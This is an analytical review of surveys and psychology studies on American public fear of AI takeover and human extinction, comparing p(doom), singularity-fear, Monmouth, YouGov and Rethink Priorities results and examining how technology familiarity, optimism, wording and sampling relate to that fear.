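People who call AI bad for humanity may be thinking only of lost jobs, so surveys that aim to measure fear of catastrophe need to ask about it. Psychologists have asked small groups of Americans about AI taking over the world or becoming uncontrollable. They also asked about personality, loneliness or experience with technology, so their studies address who fears a takeover more directly than general opinion surveys do. But they measured interest and skill in technology, not optimism about it.

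### What the p(doom) study asked

"P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", normally means the chance a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the entrepreneur Elon Musk has put it as high as 20% and that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These figures aren't all estimates of a takeover, because "doom", as Axios describes it, covers everything from people using AI to build weapons to systems that escape human control.

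Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, used the term more loosely, to mean extremely negative attitudes to AI. They surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and measured agreement with statements instead of asking for a probability. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, quotes two of the statements: "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". Guingrich and Graziano also examined whether people think AI will replace people.

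These three outcomes measure different things. Whether someone thinks AI is very bad reflects their overall opinion of it. Replacing people could mean taking their jobs, an everyday harm, or replacing the human species. Only the takeover statement is clearly about catastrophic risk, and it concerns loss of control more than extinction, since machines could rule people without killing them.

Hedrih reports that most participants disagreed with the statements that AI is very bad and that it will take over the world, but gives no percentages. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, puts the average p(doom) score at 3.40 on a scale from 1 to 7. The summary looks machine-written, so its figures need checking against the paper. If the average is right, a large minority could still be worried. For example, 55% could have answered 2, 10% could have answered 4, and the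 other 35% could have split evenly between 5 and 6.

Agreement also doesn't translate into a probability. A score of 3.40 doesn't mean that people saw a 40% chance of a takeover, even though it lies 40% of the way from 1 to 7. The words "I worry that" make the conversion even less reliable, since people can worry about a takeover they think unlikely, or use the phrase to mean "I think that".

Guingrich and Graziano recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They describe the sample as representative, but nobody in it was over 65 and most participants were between 25 and 44. Like other online samples, it may also include too few people who dislike technology, which would probably make the link between attitudes to technology and fear of AI look weaker than it is in the whole population.

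The results are also more than three years old. Hedrih's March 2026 headline is in the present tense, but respondents answered when most people's experience of advanced AI, if they had any, was a few months of using chatbots.

### Affinity for technology, personality and loneliness

The study's closest measure to technology optimism is the Affinity for Technology Interaction scale, which measures how much people like to explore and engage with technical systems. That is closer to familiarity with technology than to optimism about it.

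In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, people with more affinity for technology tended to view AI's "large-scale impact" more favourably. So did people who were more agreeable, less neurotic (less prone to anxiety and low moods) or less lonely, or who had better social health (social competence, sociability and self-esteem). The paper's abstract and Hedrih's account give the direction of these links but not their size, so they don't show whether affinity for technology mattered more than, say, loneliness.

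Neither the abstract nor Hedrih's account reports that people with more affinity for technology worried less about a takeover. That finding would be much more relevant to catastrophic risk, but it can't be inferred from the reported result, because "large-scale impact" covers far more than a takeover. The study therefore isn't yet evidence that technology familiarity predicts low fear of a takeover, let alone that technology optimism does.

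The favourable views may mostly have concerned AI's ordinary effects on society. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a later study by the same two researchers, mentions that they had adapted an existing scale of attitudes to robots to ask about AI. The scale scores positive and negative views separately, for effects on oneself and on society. According to OwnYourAI, participants in the p(doom) study averaged 5.29 out of 7 for positive effects on society and 5.06 for negative ones. If those figures are right, most participants probably expected both. People with an affinity for technology could have scored higher than others on the benefits but the same on the dangers.

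If neuroticism does predict agreement with the takeover statement, part of the link could come from the statement's wording. It begins "I worry", and neuroticism is partly a tendency to worry, so anxious people may agree with almost any statement that begins that way, whatever its subject. Asking how likely a takeover is would reduce this problem.

The scales also differ in length. The study measured all five personality traits with only ten questions, whereas the usual loneliness scale has 20 questions on loneliness alone. Short scales are noisier, so even with the coefficients side by side, neuroticism could look less important than loneliness merely because the researchers measured it less precisely.

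General anxiety, which Palm and colleagues didn't measure, could create a link between low affinity for technology and fear of a takeover even if neither affected the other. Guingrich and Graziano could check for this, since they measured neuroticism, affinity for technology and worry about a takeover in the same people. They could run a regression with agreement with the takeover statement as the only outcome, first with affinity for technology as the only predictor and then with neuroticism added. If adding neuroticism greatly shrank the coefficient on affinity, general anxiety would probably explain much of the link.

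### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The study also included an experiment in which Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned participants either to talk to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before the survey or to go straight to the questions. (Replika and Anima are companion chatbots.) People who choose to use chatbots differ in many ways from those who don't, including how much they like technology. Random assignment should roughly balance these differences between the two groups, so a clear gap in attitudes would be good evidence that the conversation caused it.

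OwnYourAI reports that talking to a chatbot had no significant effect on attitudes to AI, except that people who had done so were less interested in talking to another one. That exception could be a chance result, since the survey covered many attitudes.

If the two groups were about the same size, then each had around 200 people and the standard error of the difference between them was about 0.1 standard deviations. A real effect of 0.2 standard deviations would have had only about an even chance of being statistically significant. So the experiment is reasonable evidence against a large effect of a short conversation, but not against a small one.

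Ten minutes is also very little experience compared with years of using computers, so the result doesn't rule out that familiarity slowly makes people more relaxed about AI.

The researchers' later study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, involved much more exposure to a chatbot. It assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It also measured affinity for technology and attitudes to AI, but its hypotheses were about people's social lives and their use of the chatbot, not about fear of AI.

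### Fear of a technological singularity

Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, studied fear of the singularity, which is much closer to fear of losing control of AI. They define the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes self-improving. They surveyed 159 Americans, also from Prolific, who were better educated and more left-leaning than the US population. The researchers recruited participants partly by programming skill, and 39% could program.

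Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with seven statements of fear. One was about AI that would "surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable", and another was about fear for future generations if the singularity happens. A person could agree with the latter while thinking the singularity almost impossible, so the ratings measure how frightening people find the idea more than how likely they think it is.

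The average fear score was 3.38, a little above the middle of the scale. But the same people were mildly positive about AI itself, with an average of 4.79 out of 7 on four pairs of words such as bad–good and dangerous–safe. The table gives the correlations of both measures with other answers. (For programming skills, the signs here are the reverse of those in the paper, which gave people without the skills the higher code.)

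| Measure | Fear of the singularity | Attitude to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good feelings about the singularity | −0.58 | 0.57 |
| Expecting bad consequences from it | 0.51 | −0.35 |
| Expecting good consequences from it | −0.28 | 0.58 |
| Attitude to AI | −0.30 | |
| Use of AI | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| Programming skills | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Age | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Religiosity | 0.15 | 0.07 |

In Coelho and colleagues' data, people's attitudes to AI correlated more strongly with the benefits they expected from the singularity than with the harms, while fear correlated more strongly with the harms. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either difference. Similarly, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that expected benefits strongly predicted support for using AI but not support for governing it. General technology optimism is largely a belief about benefits, so it might predict attitudes to AI better than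 it predicts fear of losing control of AI. Coelho and colleagues' data can't test this because they didn't measure technology optimism.

The expected harms and benefits were also fairly ordinary, such as more loneliness or more jobs. The correlation of 0.51 is therefore between fear of the singularity and the expectation of everyday harms from AI, and it may partly reflect general pessimism about AI.

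Attitudes to AI only weakly predicted fear of the singularity, with a correlation of −0.30, and accounted for about 9% of the variation in it. Even that may overstate the link between the two opinions, because one of the four word pairs used to measure attitudes was about whether AI is dangerous or safe. Surveys that ask only whether AI is good or bad, such as the World Values Survey, therefore probably miss most of what distinguishes people who fear losing control of AI from people who don't.

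Neither of the study's two measures of technology familiarity had a significant link with fear, but with only 159 people, this is weak evidence. The 95% interval for programming skills runs from about −0.29 to 0.02, so the data are compatible with no link or with one as strong as the link between fear and attitudes to AI. Programming skills had no correlation at all with attitudes to AI, although the paper's discussion describes programmers as more positive. In Zhang and Dafoe's much larger survey, programming experience had one of the strongest links with support for AI. Gender did predict fear of the singularity. In about 63% of all possible pairs of a woman and a man, the woman was more fearful (counting ties as half).

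### How fear can appear to make people like AI

Coelho and colleagues also fitted a structural equation model, the method O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used. In their model, fear and general feelings about the singularity affect the consequences people expect, and all three affect attitudes to AI. The total effect of fear on attitudes was positive, at 0.32, even though the raw correlation between them was −0.30. The positive effect would suggest that more fearful people like AI more.

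The sign changed because the model compares people who have equally good feelings about the singularity. Fear and good feelings overlap heavily, with a correlation of −0.58, so holding one constant removes much of the other. With just these two predictors, the raw correlations give fear this standardised coefficient:

(−0.30 − 0.57 × (−0.58)) ÷ (1 − 0.58²) = 0.03 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.05

The adjusted association is thus close to zero in the raw scores. The rest of the 0.32 probably comes from how the model estimates hidden traits from the answers. When two traits overlap this much, small changes in method can greatly alter their coefficients.

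The result is best read as showing that fear of losing control is a poor predictor of someone's attitude to AI once their general feelings about the singularity are known, not that fear makes people fonder of AI. Coelho and colleagues reasonably conclude that such fears don't always turn into negative attitudes to AI. They also suggest that public resistance to AI may be fairly low, partly because they found no significant link between fear and expecting bad consequences. But their table gives a correlation of 0.51 for that link, and 159 people from a research website are a poor basis for judging public resistance.

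### Enthusiasts who also see a danger

Favourable views of AI may sometimes go with a greater sense of danger. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* examined four attitudes to ChatGPT, including the view that it is a danger to humanity. People with negative attitudes to AI in general were more likely to hold this view, but among women in the study's Serbian sample, positive attitudes to AI also predicted it.

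The researchers suggest that people who like AI may know more about ChatGPT, including its risks. This is plausible and would fit the idea that people who think a technology is powerful more easily believe in its dangers. But the pattern appeared in only one subgroup, so it may well be due to chance. The predictor was also optimism about AI rather than about technology in general, and a "danger to humanity" could mean something short of catastrophe, such as widespread misinformation.

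If technology optimism does reduce fear of losing control, the link may be quite weak. Suppose that it has a correlation of 0.30 with attitudes to AI, and that it is related to fear only through those attitudes. Using the correlation of −0.30 between attitudes and fear from the singularity study, the correlation between optimism and fear would be:

0.30 × (−0.30) = −0.09

A study would need nearly 1,000 people, more than twice the p(doom) sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. The first figure is only an assumption, and optimism could also be related to fear in other ways, so the true correlation may be stronger or weaker.

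### A larger survey with both kinds of question

Few recent studies seem to have given the same people both a general technology scale and a question about catastrophe, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how the two are related. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey about the use of AI in public discussion of political issues, included both, and 1,850 people answered them.

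The three statements in its technology scale don't mention AI. They are about whether technology makes respondents feel more in control of their daily activities, helps them manage their time and makes them more productive. The average score was 4.63 out of 7. The scale is a better measure of optimism than affinity for technology, but it covers only the respondent's own life. Three other statements cover the risks of technology and may come closer to techno-skepticism.

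The same people gave an average of 4.91 out of 7 to a statement that unchecked AI development could pose an existential danger. The words "unchecked" and "could" make it much easier to agree with than a statement that AI will take over the world. An optimist who trusts governments and engineers to keep AI in check could agree without being worried. This may partly explain why people leaned towards agreement here, while most participants in the p(doom) study disagreed that they worried about a takeover.

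The two averages don't show whether optimists were less worried, since they would be the same if optimists were more worried than everyone else or no different. The survey used its technology scales to explain views of AI in political discussion, not fear of existential danger, but it collected the answers needed for the comparison. With 1,850 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.02, so even a correlation as weak as −0.09 should be easy to detect.

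## Polls on human extinction from AI and the predictors they include

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI since at least 2015, often in samples of a thousand or more, which make weak correlations easier to detect. They ask about extinction more explicitly than most of the psychologists did, but they seldom ask the same people what they think of technology in general.

### Monmouth's polls of 2015 and 2023

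In spring 2015, Monmouth University telephoned a random sample of 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually "pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen percent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried.

The poll didn't include a question on whether technology improves the world, but it did include one on how much people relied on computers and technology in daily life, which measures familiarity rather than optimism. People who relied on them more were less likely to worry about extinction. Among those who didn't rely on them at all, 56% were worried about the threat to humanity, compared with 51% of those who relied on them "not much", 46% of those who relied on them somewhat, and 36% of those who relied on them a great deal.

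Education probably explains part of the link. Graduates were much less worried than people with no more than a high-school education (28% against 54%) and about twice as likely to rely on technology a great deal. Monmouth published no adjusted figures, but the effect can be estimated roughly by assuming that 42% of the sample had a high-school education or less, 29% had some college and 29% were graduates, which closely reproduces Monmouth's totals. If worry depended on education alone, about 41% of the heaviest users and 52% of non-users would have been worried. That 11-point gap is about half the observed gap of 20 points, which is itself uncertain by about 11 points either way because only about 100 people said they didn't rely on technology at all.

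Among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 49% expected thinking machines to help people's quality of life, compared with 25% of those who had heard nothing. But similar shares of the two groups were worried about the threat to humanity, at 44% and 47% respectively.

Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question with 805 adults in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. By then 55% were worried about human extinction from AI, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25%. Overall views of AI had hardly changed, with 41% expecting more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015. Asking only about overall views would therefore not have revealed the increase in worry about extinction.

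Monmouth asked about reliance on technology again in 2023, but its report doesn't break down worry by level of reliance. The share of people relying on technology a great deal rose from 37% to 47% between the two polls, so growing reliance evidently didn't make the public as a whole less worried.

### How wording changes the answer

Between January and May 2023, Monmouth, Reuters, YouGov and the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans about AI's threat to humanity, with very different results. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports the Reuters findings. YouGov ran two online polls in April. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the Rethink Priorities survey of 2,444 adults, also from April. Elsey and Moss recruited participants through Prolific and statistically adjusted the results to match the population.

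| Question, in substance | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI pose risks to humanity? | Reuters | 61% yes |
| How worried are you that AI could threaten the human race's existence? | Monmouth University | 55% very or somewhat |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov | 46% very or somewhat |
| How likely is AI to end the human race, at any time? | YouGov | 44% very or somewhat |
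| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | Elsey and Moss | 22% moderately or more |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? | Elsey and Moss | 9% moderately or more |
| Which one of these is most likely to cause extinction? | Elsey and Moss | 4% AI |

Elsey and Moss's estimates of likelihood are much lower than YouGov's partly because of the time limit and partly because they offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which isn't included in the 22% or the 9%. YouGov's mildest "likely" answer was "somewhat likely", which is included in its 44%.

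YouGov tested whether the way it asked about concern affected the answers. In its first April poll, the question came just after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have alarmed people. In the second, YouGov moved the question to later in the survey, asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible. Ten percent chose that answer, and YouGov didn't ask them how concerned they were. The share concerned was still 46%. This is good evidence that the figure doesn't depend on one alarming introduction, but YouGov changed several things at once, so some changes could have raised concern while others lowered it.

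AI ranked fifth among the nine possible causes of human extinction, well behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each concerned 66% of respondents. Alien invasion ranked last, at 25%. Before naming any cause, YouGov had asked about the end of humanity in general, and only 43% were concerned, fewer than were later concerned about AI. Naming a danger seems to make people more likely to say they are concerned about it.

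Another result suggests the same. In a 2024 survey of 1,452 adults in Great Britain, Rethink Priorities asked people to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction within 100 years, and about 9% mentioned AI. In an earlier YouGov poll that gave the British public a list to choose from, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities points out that some of the difference may arise because people think it looks silly to bring up killer robots unprompted.

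Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Many of the people who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction therefore probably did not worry much about AI in daily life.

### Age, AI use and who answers

Monmouth and YouGov also found opposite age patterns. In January 2023, Monmouth found more worry among people aged 55 and over (61%) than among those under 35 (46%). In April, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, but only 30% of those aged 65 and over. Elsey and Moss's results were closer to YouGov's, since older people were less inclined to think extinction at all likely.

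The age bands and questions differ, and AI was often in the news between the two polls, but the way the pollsters reached people may matter more. Monmouth telephoned its respondents, while YouGov and Rethink Priorities used online panels, which probably include too few people who dislike technology. If older people who avoid technology are among the most worried, as Monmouth's 2015 figures suggest, online polls would understate their age group's worry. Elsey and Moss found some support for this in their own online sample, where infrequent internet users tended, if anything, to be more concerned about AI.

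In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction from AI, against 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the gap doesn't come from AI users worrying more about everything. Age could explain part of it, because young people were more concerned and probably used AI more.

MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a similar result from a YouGov survey in late 2024. Of people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. But YouGov (2025) found that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, about twice the share among the whole public. Frequent users may therefore be both more hopeful about AI and more concerned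 about extinction, although these figures come from different years.

### Extinction concern from 2024 to 2026

YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are about AI ending the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. YouGov's *AI* (2026) found 45% among 1,099 adult citizens surveyed between 31 March and 2 April 2026, including 18% who were very concerned. After three years of rapid progress in AI, concern by this measure was almost the same as in April 2023. Each figure has a margin of error of around four points, so the small changes mean little, but the dip and recovery are probably real.

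Plainly worded questions about likelihood still give lower figures. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. The 25% in the title are those who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high.

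These figures imply that, allowing for rounding, about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two priorities, compared with about 5% of other voters. Believing extinction likely seems to have had little to do with whether voters made AI a priority. A poll that measured fear of extinction by political priority would miss nearly everyone who thinks extinction likely.

Some headlines go much further, such as Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, which covers a Yahoo survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran in October 2025. In that survey, 61% called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, at least a tenth of respondents thought both outcomes likely. AI could destroy humanity without being smarter than people, for example by launching missiles in error, but some respondents probably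 agreed with each statement without considering the other.

### Expecting good or harm from AI

The 2023 survey by Elsey and Moss is useful mainly because it asked the same people about several attitudes to AI. Respondents said whether AI would do more good or more harm, which measures optimism about AI specifically. They also rated the likelihood of extinction and of AI becoming more intelligent than people, and said how much they worried and whether they supported a pause in some AI research.

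Even optimism about AI itself depends heavily on how the question is worded. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of adults expected more good than harm from AI. Less than three months earlier, Monmouth had found that only 9% did. Monmouth had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something more threatening. Its question also offered only three answers, and 46% chose the middle one, that AI would do equal amounts of good and harm.

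Elsey and Moss used regressions to see which attitudes went together, controlling for the other attitudes in each model and for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. They assumed that each step up a scale, such as from "slightly" to "moderately" likely, moved the outcome in the same direction, but not necessarily by the same amount.

People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried much more about its negative effects. Expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry, and expecting AI to surpass human intelligence less strongly still. Elsey and Moss suggest that people are more likely to dwell on job loss than on the end of humanity because job loss is easier to imagine. But they note that the good-or-harm question may capture every kind of complaint about AI. Its wording also overlaps with that of the worry question.

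Expecting harm and expecting extinction were each associated with support for a pause, even with the other held constant, so the two answers aren't interchangeable. However, extinction wasn't the outcome in any of these regressions. Elsey and Moss publish a chart of correlations between the AI questions, including good-or-harm and extinction, but they don't discuss that pair, and the correlations aren't adjusted for age or anything else.

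Even a strong link between those two answers wouldn't establish one for general technology optimism, because many people who like technology don't feel the same about AI. In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 American adult citizens how technology had affected their own lives, and 62% said positively. Only 30% said the same of AI. So at least 32% of the whole sample, or just over half of those who were positive about technology, did not call AI's effect on their lives positive. A researcher who used optimism about AI to measure optimism about technology would wrongly count all of these people as not optimistic.

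### Trust, perceived risk and support for restrictions

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey comes closer to asking about extinction and trust together. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock and colleagues use its responses from May to July 2023 to test what predicts support for slowing AI development and banning advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans.

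Average agreement with the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction was 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint. The researchers averaged responses to this statement and three others, about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations, and called the result perceived risk. People agreed more with each of the other three statements, which could refer to everyday harms. So the index measures catastrophic risk only in part, although answers to the four statements were closely related.

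The table gives standardised coefficients from regressions that also held constant demographics, politics and exposure to AI.

| Predictor | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI | Slowing AI, with perceived risk included | Banning advanced AI, with perceived risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
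| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both policies. Including it roughly halved the coefficients for trust in AI, which would fit with people who trust AI opposing restrictions partly because they see less danger. Some of the link between perceived risk and support for bans may come from respondents' tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, because all the statements about risk and bans are worded in the same direction. The slowdown measure is less prone to this problem because it includes one reversed statement, and its link with perceived risk is a little weaker.

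Trust in the government to regulate AI had almost no correlation on its own with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or banning advanced systems (−0.01). People who trusted the government on this also tended to trust AI and the companies that make it, and people who trusted AI and its makers wanted fewer restrictions. More trust in government went with more support for restrictions only among people with equal trust in AI and its makers.

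Trust in AI had a correlation of −0.43 with perceived risk, and exposure to AI, the paper's measure of familiarity, had a correlation of only −0.11. The trust measure covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI, and the analysis included no question about technology in general. The data are openly available, so researchers could test whether trust in AI predicts responses to the extinction statement alone.

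### Technology optimism and extinction in one poll

YouGov's early 2026 survey is the closest of these polls to a direct test. YouGov asked people how technology had affected their own lives and how concerned they were that a technology would end the human race. On the second question, 41% were very or somewhat concerned, but it didn't name AI, so some of those concerned were surely thinking of nuclear weapons. The optimism question also covered only the respondent's own life.

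YouGov's article doesn't compare the two answers, and the totals alone are compatible with almost any link between them. Concern among people who were positive about technology could be as low as 5%, if everyone else was concerned, or as high as 66%, if nobody else was.

The article does report that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, about the same share as in the public as a whole, so this kind of familiarity made little difference. According to YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), people who had worked in the industry made up 16% of the sample, or about 350 people. With a group that size, a very large difference is unlikely, but a modest one could still exist.

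For each main poll, the table lists the predictor closest to general technology optimism. "None reported" means that the pollster's published account includes no measure of such optimism. YouGov left 55 questions out of its published results for spring 2026, so that survey may contain one.

| Poll | General technology optimism | Closest other predictor | Published breakdown or data |
|---|---|---|---|
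| Monmouth University, 2015 | None reported | Reliance on technology | Extinction worry by reliance and demographics |
| Monmouth University, 2023 | None reported | Reliance on technology | Demographics |
| YouGov, April 2023 | None reported | Use of AI | Extinction concern by AI use and age |
| Elsey and Moss, 2023 | None reported | Good or harm from AI | Correlation chart; regressions for other outcomes |
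| AIMS, 2023 | None in the analysis | Trust in AI | Open raw data |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | None reported | None | Regressions on demographics and vote |
| YouGov, June 2025 | None reported | Use of AI | AI's effect on society by AI use, but not extinction concern |
| YouGov, February to March 2026 | Yes, for one's own life | Work in the technology industry | Extinction concern by party and technology work |
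| YouGov, March to April 2026 | None reported | Use of AI; effect of AI on society | Demographics, party and vote |
| The Argument, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Full tables for paying subscribers |

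## Everyday and catastrophic worries in the same respondents

General technology optimism is most clearly linked to worry about AI in survey questions about everyday harms, such as the General Social Survey's question about jobs. These links would also be evidence about worry over catastrophe if the people who worry most about everyday harms also worry most about extinction and loss of control. If the two kinds of worry were unrelated, optimism could predict the first without predicting the second.

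### Sixteen concerns about AI

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, recruited 403 Americans online. They rated their concern about 16 possible effects of AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Travis M.'s *Study Report* ranks the concerns by average score. The table groups them by type, with the ranks in brackets.

| Kind of concern | Concerns |
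|---|---|
| Closest to catastrophic risk | Ceding more and more control to AI (7), superintelligence (13) |
| Weapons and political power | Authoritarian control (3), concentration of power (5), autonomous weapons (6) |
| Everyday harms | Misinformation (1), scams and manipulation (2), job losses (4), ideological bias (8), plagiarism (9), discrimination (10), inequality (11), secret use of AI (12), low-quality content (14), relationships with AI (15) |
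| Harm to AI systems | AI suffering (16) |

The item on the list closest to extinction is superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". A random half of the participants also read a longer description warning that an out-of-control superintelligence could end all life on earth, while the other 200 read nothing about extinction.

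"Ceding control" is a weak substitute for a question about losing control permanently. Its longer description covers algorithms that choose advertisements and videos, and people gradually making fewer decisions. Someone could worry a great deal about that and still think people could switch the algorithms off.

Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but its average score was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Travis M. notes in *What's scaring people about AI?*, a shorter account of the study, that the top three concerns scored clearly above the rest and AI suffering clearly below. The 12 in between scored close together, so their exact order is uncertain.

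The ranking also can't show whether the same people hold both kinds of worry, which depends on how the two correlate across respondents. Everyone might worry a bit less about superintelligence than about scams, and the people most worried about scams could still be the most worried about superintelligence.

### One general worry or several

All 16 concerns were positively correlated with one another, at 0.48 on average, close to the typical correlation of about 0.46 implied by Palm and colleagues' eight-item concern scale. Each correlation was significant at p < 0.002, which in a sample of 403 requires a correlation of at least about 0.15. People who worried more about superintelligence therefore tended to worry more about every everyday harm, if only slightly in some cases.

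Concern about superintelligence could still be only weakly correlated with the other concerns, because the average covers 120 pairs of concerns and superintelligence is in only 15 of them. If those 15 correlations averaged 0.20, the other 105 would need to average only 0.52 to give the same overall average.

Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, which looks for hidden traits that could explain why answers correlate. One factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in the answers. He concludes that people have something like an overall level of concern about AI, and measures it by averaging their 16 ratings. The correlations imply a reliability of about 0.94 for this score, so it consistently measures whatever the 16 answers share.

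The 50% mostly follows from the average correlation, though, so it isn't separate evidence. If all 16 concerns correlated at exactly 0.48 with one another, the first factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation.

All 16 questions ran in the same direction, so a habit of choosing high numbers may also explain part of the correlation among the answers, as it may for the AIMS statements on risk.

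Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reached what looks like the opposite result. In their factor analysis, existential risks (the catastrophic kind) and immediate risks belonged to different factors. But two worries can be distinct and still be closely related. Suppose a survey asks about eight everyday and eight catastrophic worries, with correlations of 0.55 between worries of the same kind and 0.40 between worries of different kinds. The first two factors would then account for these shares of the variation:

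first factor = (1 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.40) ÷ 16 = 50%

second factor = (1 + 7 × 0.55 − 8 × 0.40) ÷ 16 = 10%

The first factor is general worry about AI, and the second separates people who worry more about everyday harms from people who worry more about catastrophe. So a dominant factor like Clearer Thinking's is compatible with two distinct kinds of worry. Clearer Thinking's survey was also unlikely to reveal a separate catastrophic factor, because it had at most two items that could belong to one.

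An overall score is therefore a reasonable summary of how worried someone is about AI in general, but a poor measure of how much they fear a catastrophe, because superintelligence makes up only a sixteenth of the score.

### Who worried more

Travis M. used regression to see which characteristics predicted overall concern. The predictors were age, gender, education, self-rated knowledge of AI, three measures of conservatism, social class, income, how urban the respondent's area was, religiosity and spirituality. Together they explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Twelve predictors would explain about 3% by chance in a sample this size, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%.

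Technology optimism wasn't among the 12. The overall score is so consistent that little of the unexplained 92% can be random noise in individual answers, so a predictor that Clearer Thinking didn't measure could explain much of it. That predictor could be technology optimism, but it could equally be general anxiety or a preference for high numbers.

Women were more concerned than men by about a quarter of a point, and more spiritual people were also somewhat more concerned. Self-rated knowledge of AI made no detectable difference, another case in which familiarity did not predict worry. Travis M. also found no sign that concern rises and then falls with knowledge, although only ten participants called themselves experts.

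None of the three measures of conservatism predicted overall concern, but they overlap heavily, and a regression that includes all three can make each look unimportant. On its own, conservatism correlated at −0.22 with concern about inequality and −0.16 with concern about discrimination. Travis M. reports no such link for the other 14 concerns.

This is a reason to be careful about applying findings on one worry to another. Conservatives were less worried about inequality, probably because of their views on inequality rather than on AI, so there is no particular reason to expect the same link with worry about superintelligence. Weak links may still exist, because Travis M. lists only correlations stronger than 0.15. Spirituality looked more like a predictor of general worry, with correlations of 0.25 for autonomous weapons, 0.21 for relationships with AI and 0.20 for superintelligence.

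We could infer a fair amount about concern over catastrophe from results on everyday harms if technology optimism works like spirituality, but very little if it works like conservatism.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. If so, everyday and catastrophic worries would compete for attention, and a factor that predicts less of one might predict more of the other.

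Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits, or none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

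The table compares people who read about existential risks with people who read nothing. The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 are usually considered statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | 0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | Third | 0.25 | 0.01 |
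| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | 0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | Third | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Third | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Third | 0.11 | 0.67 |

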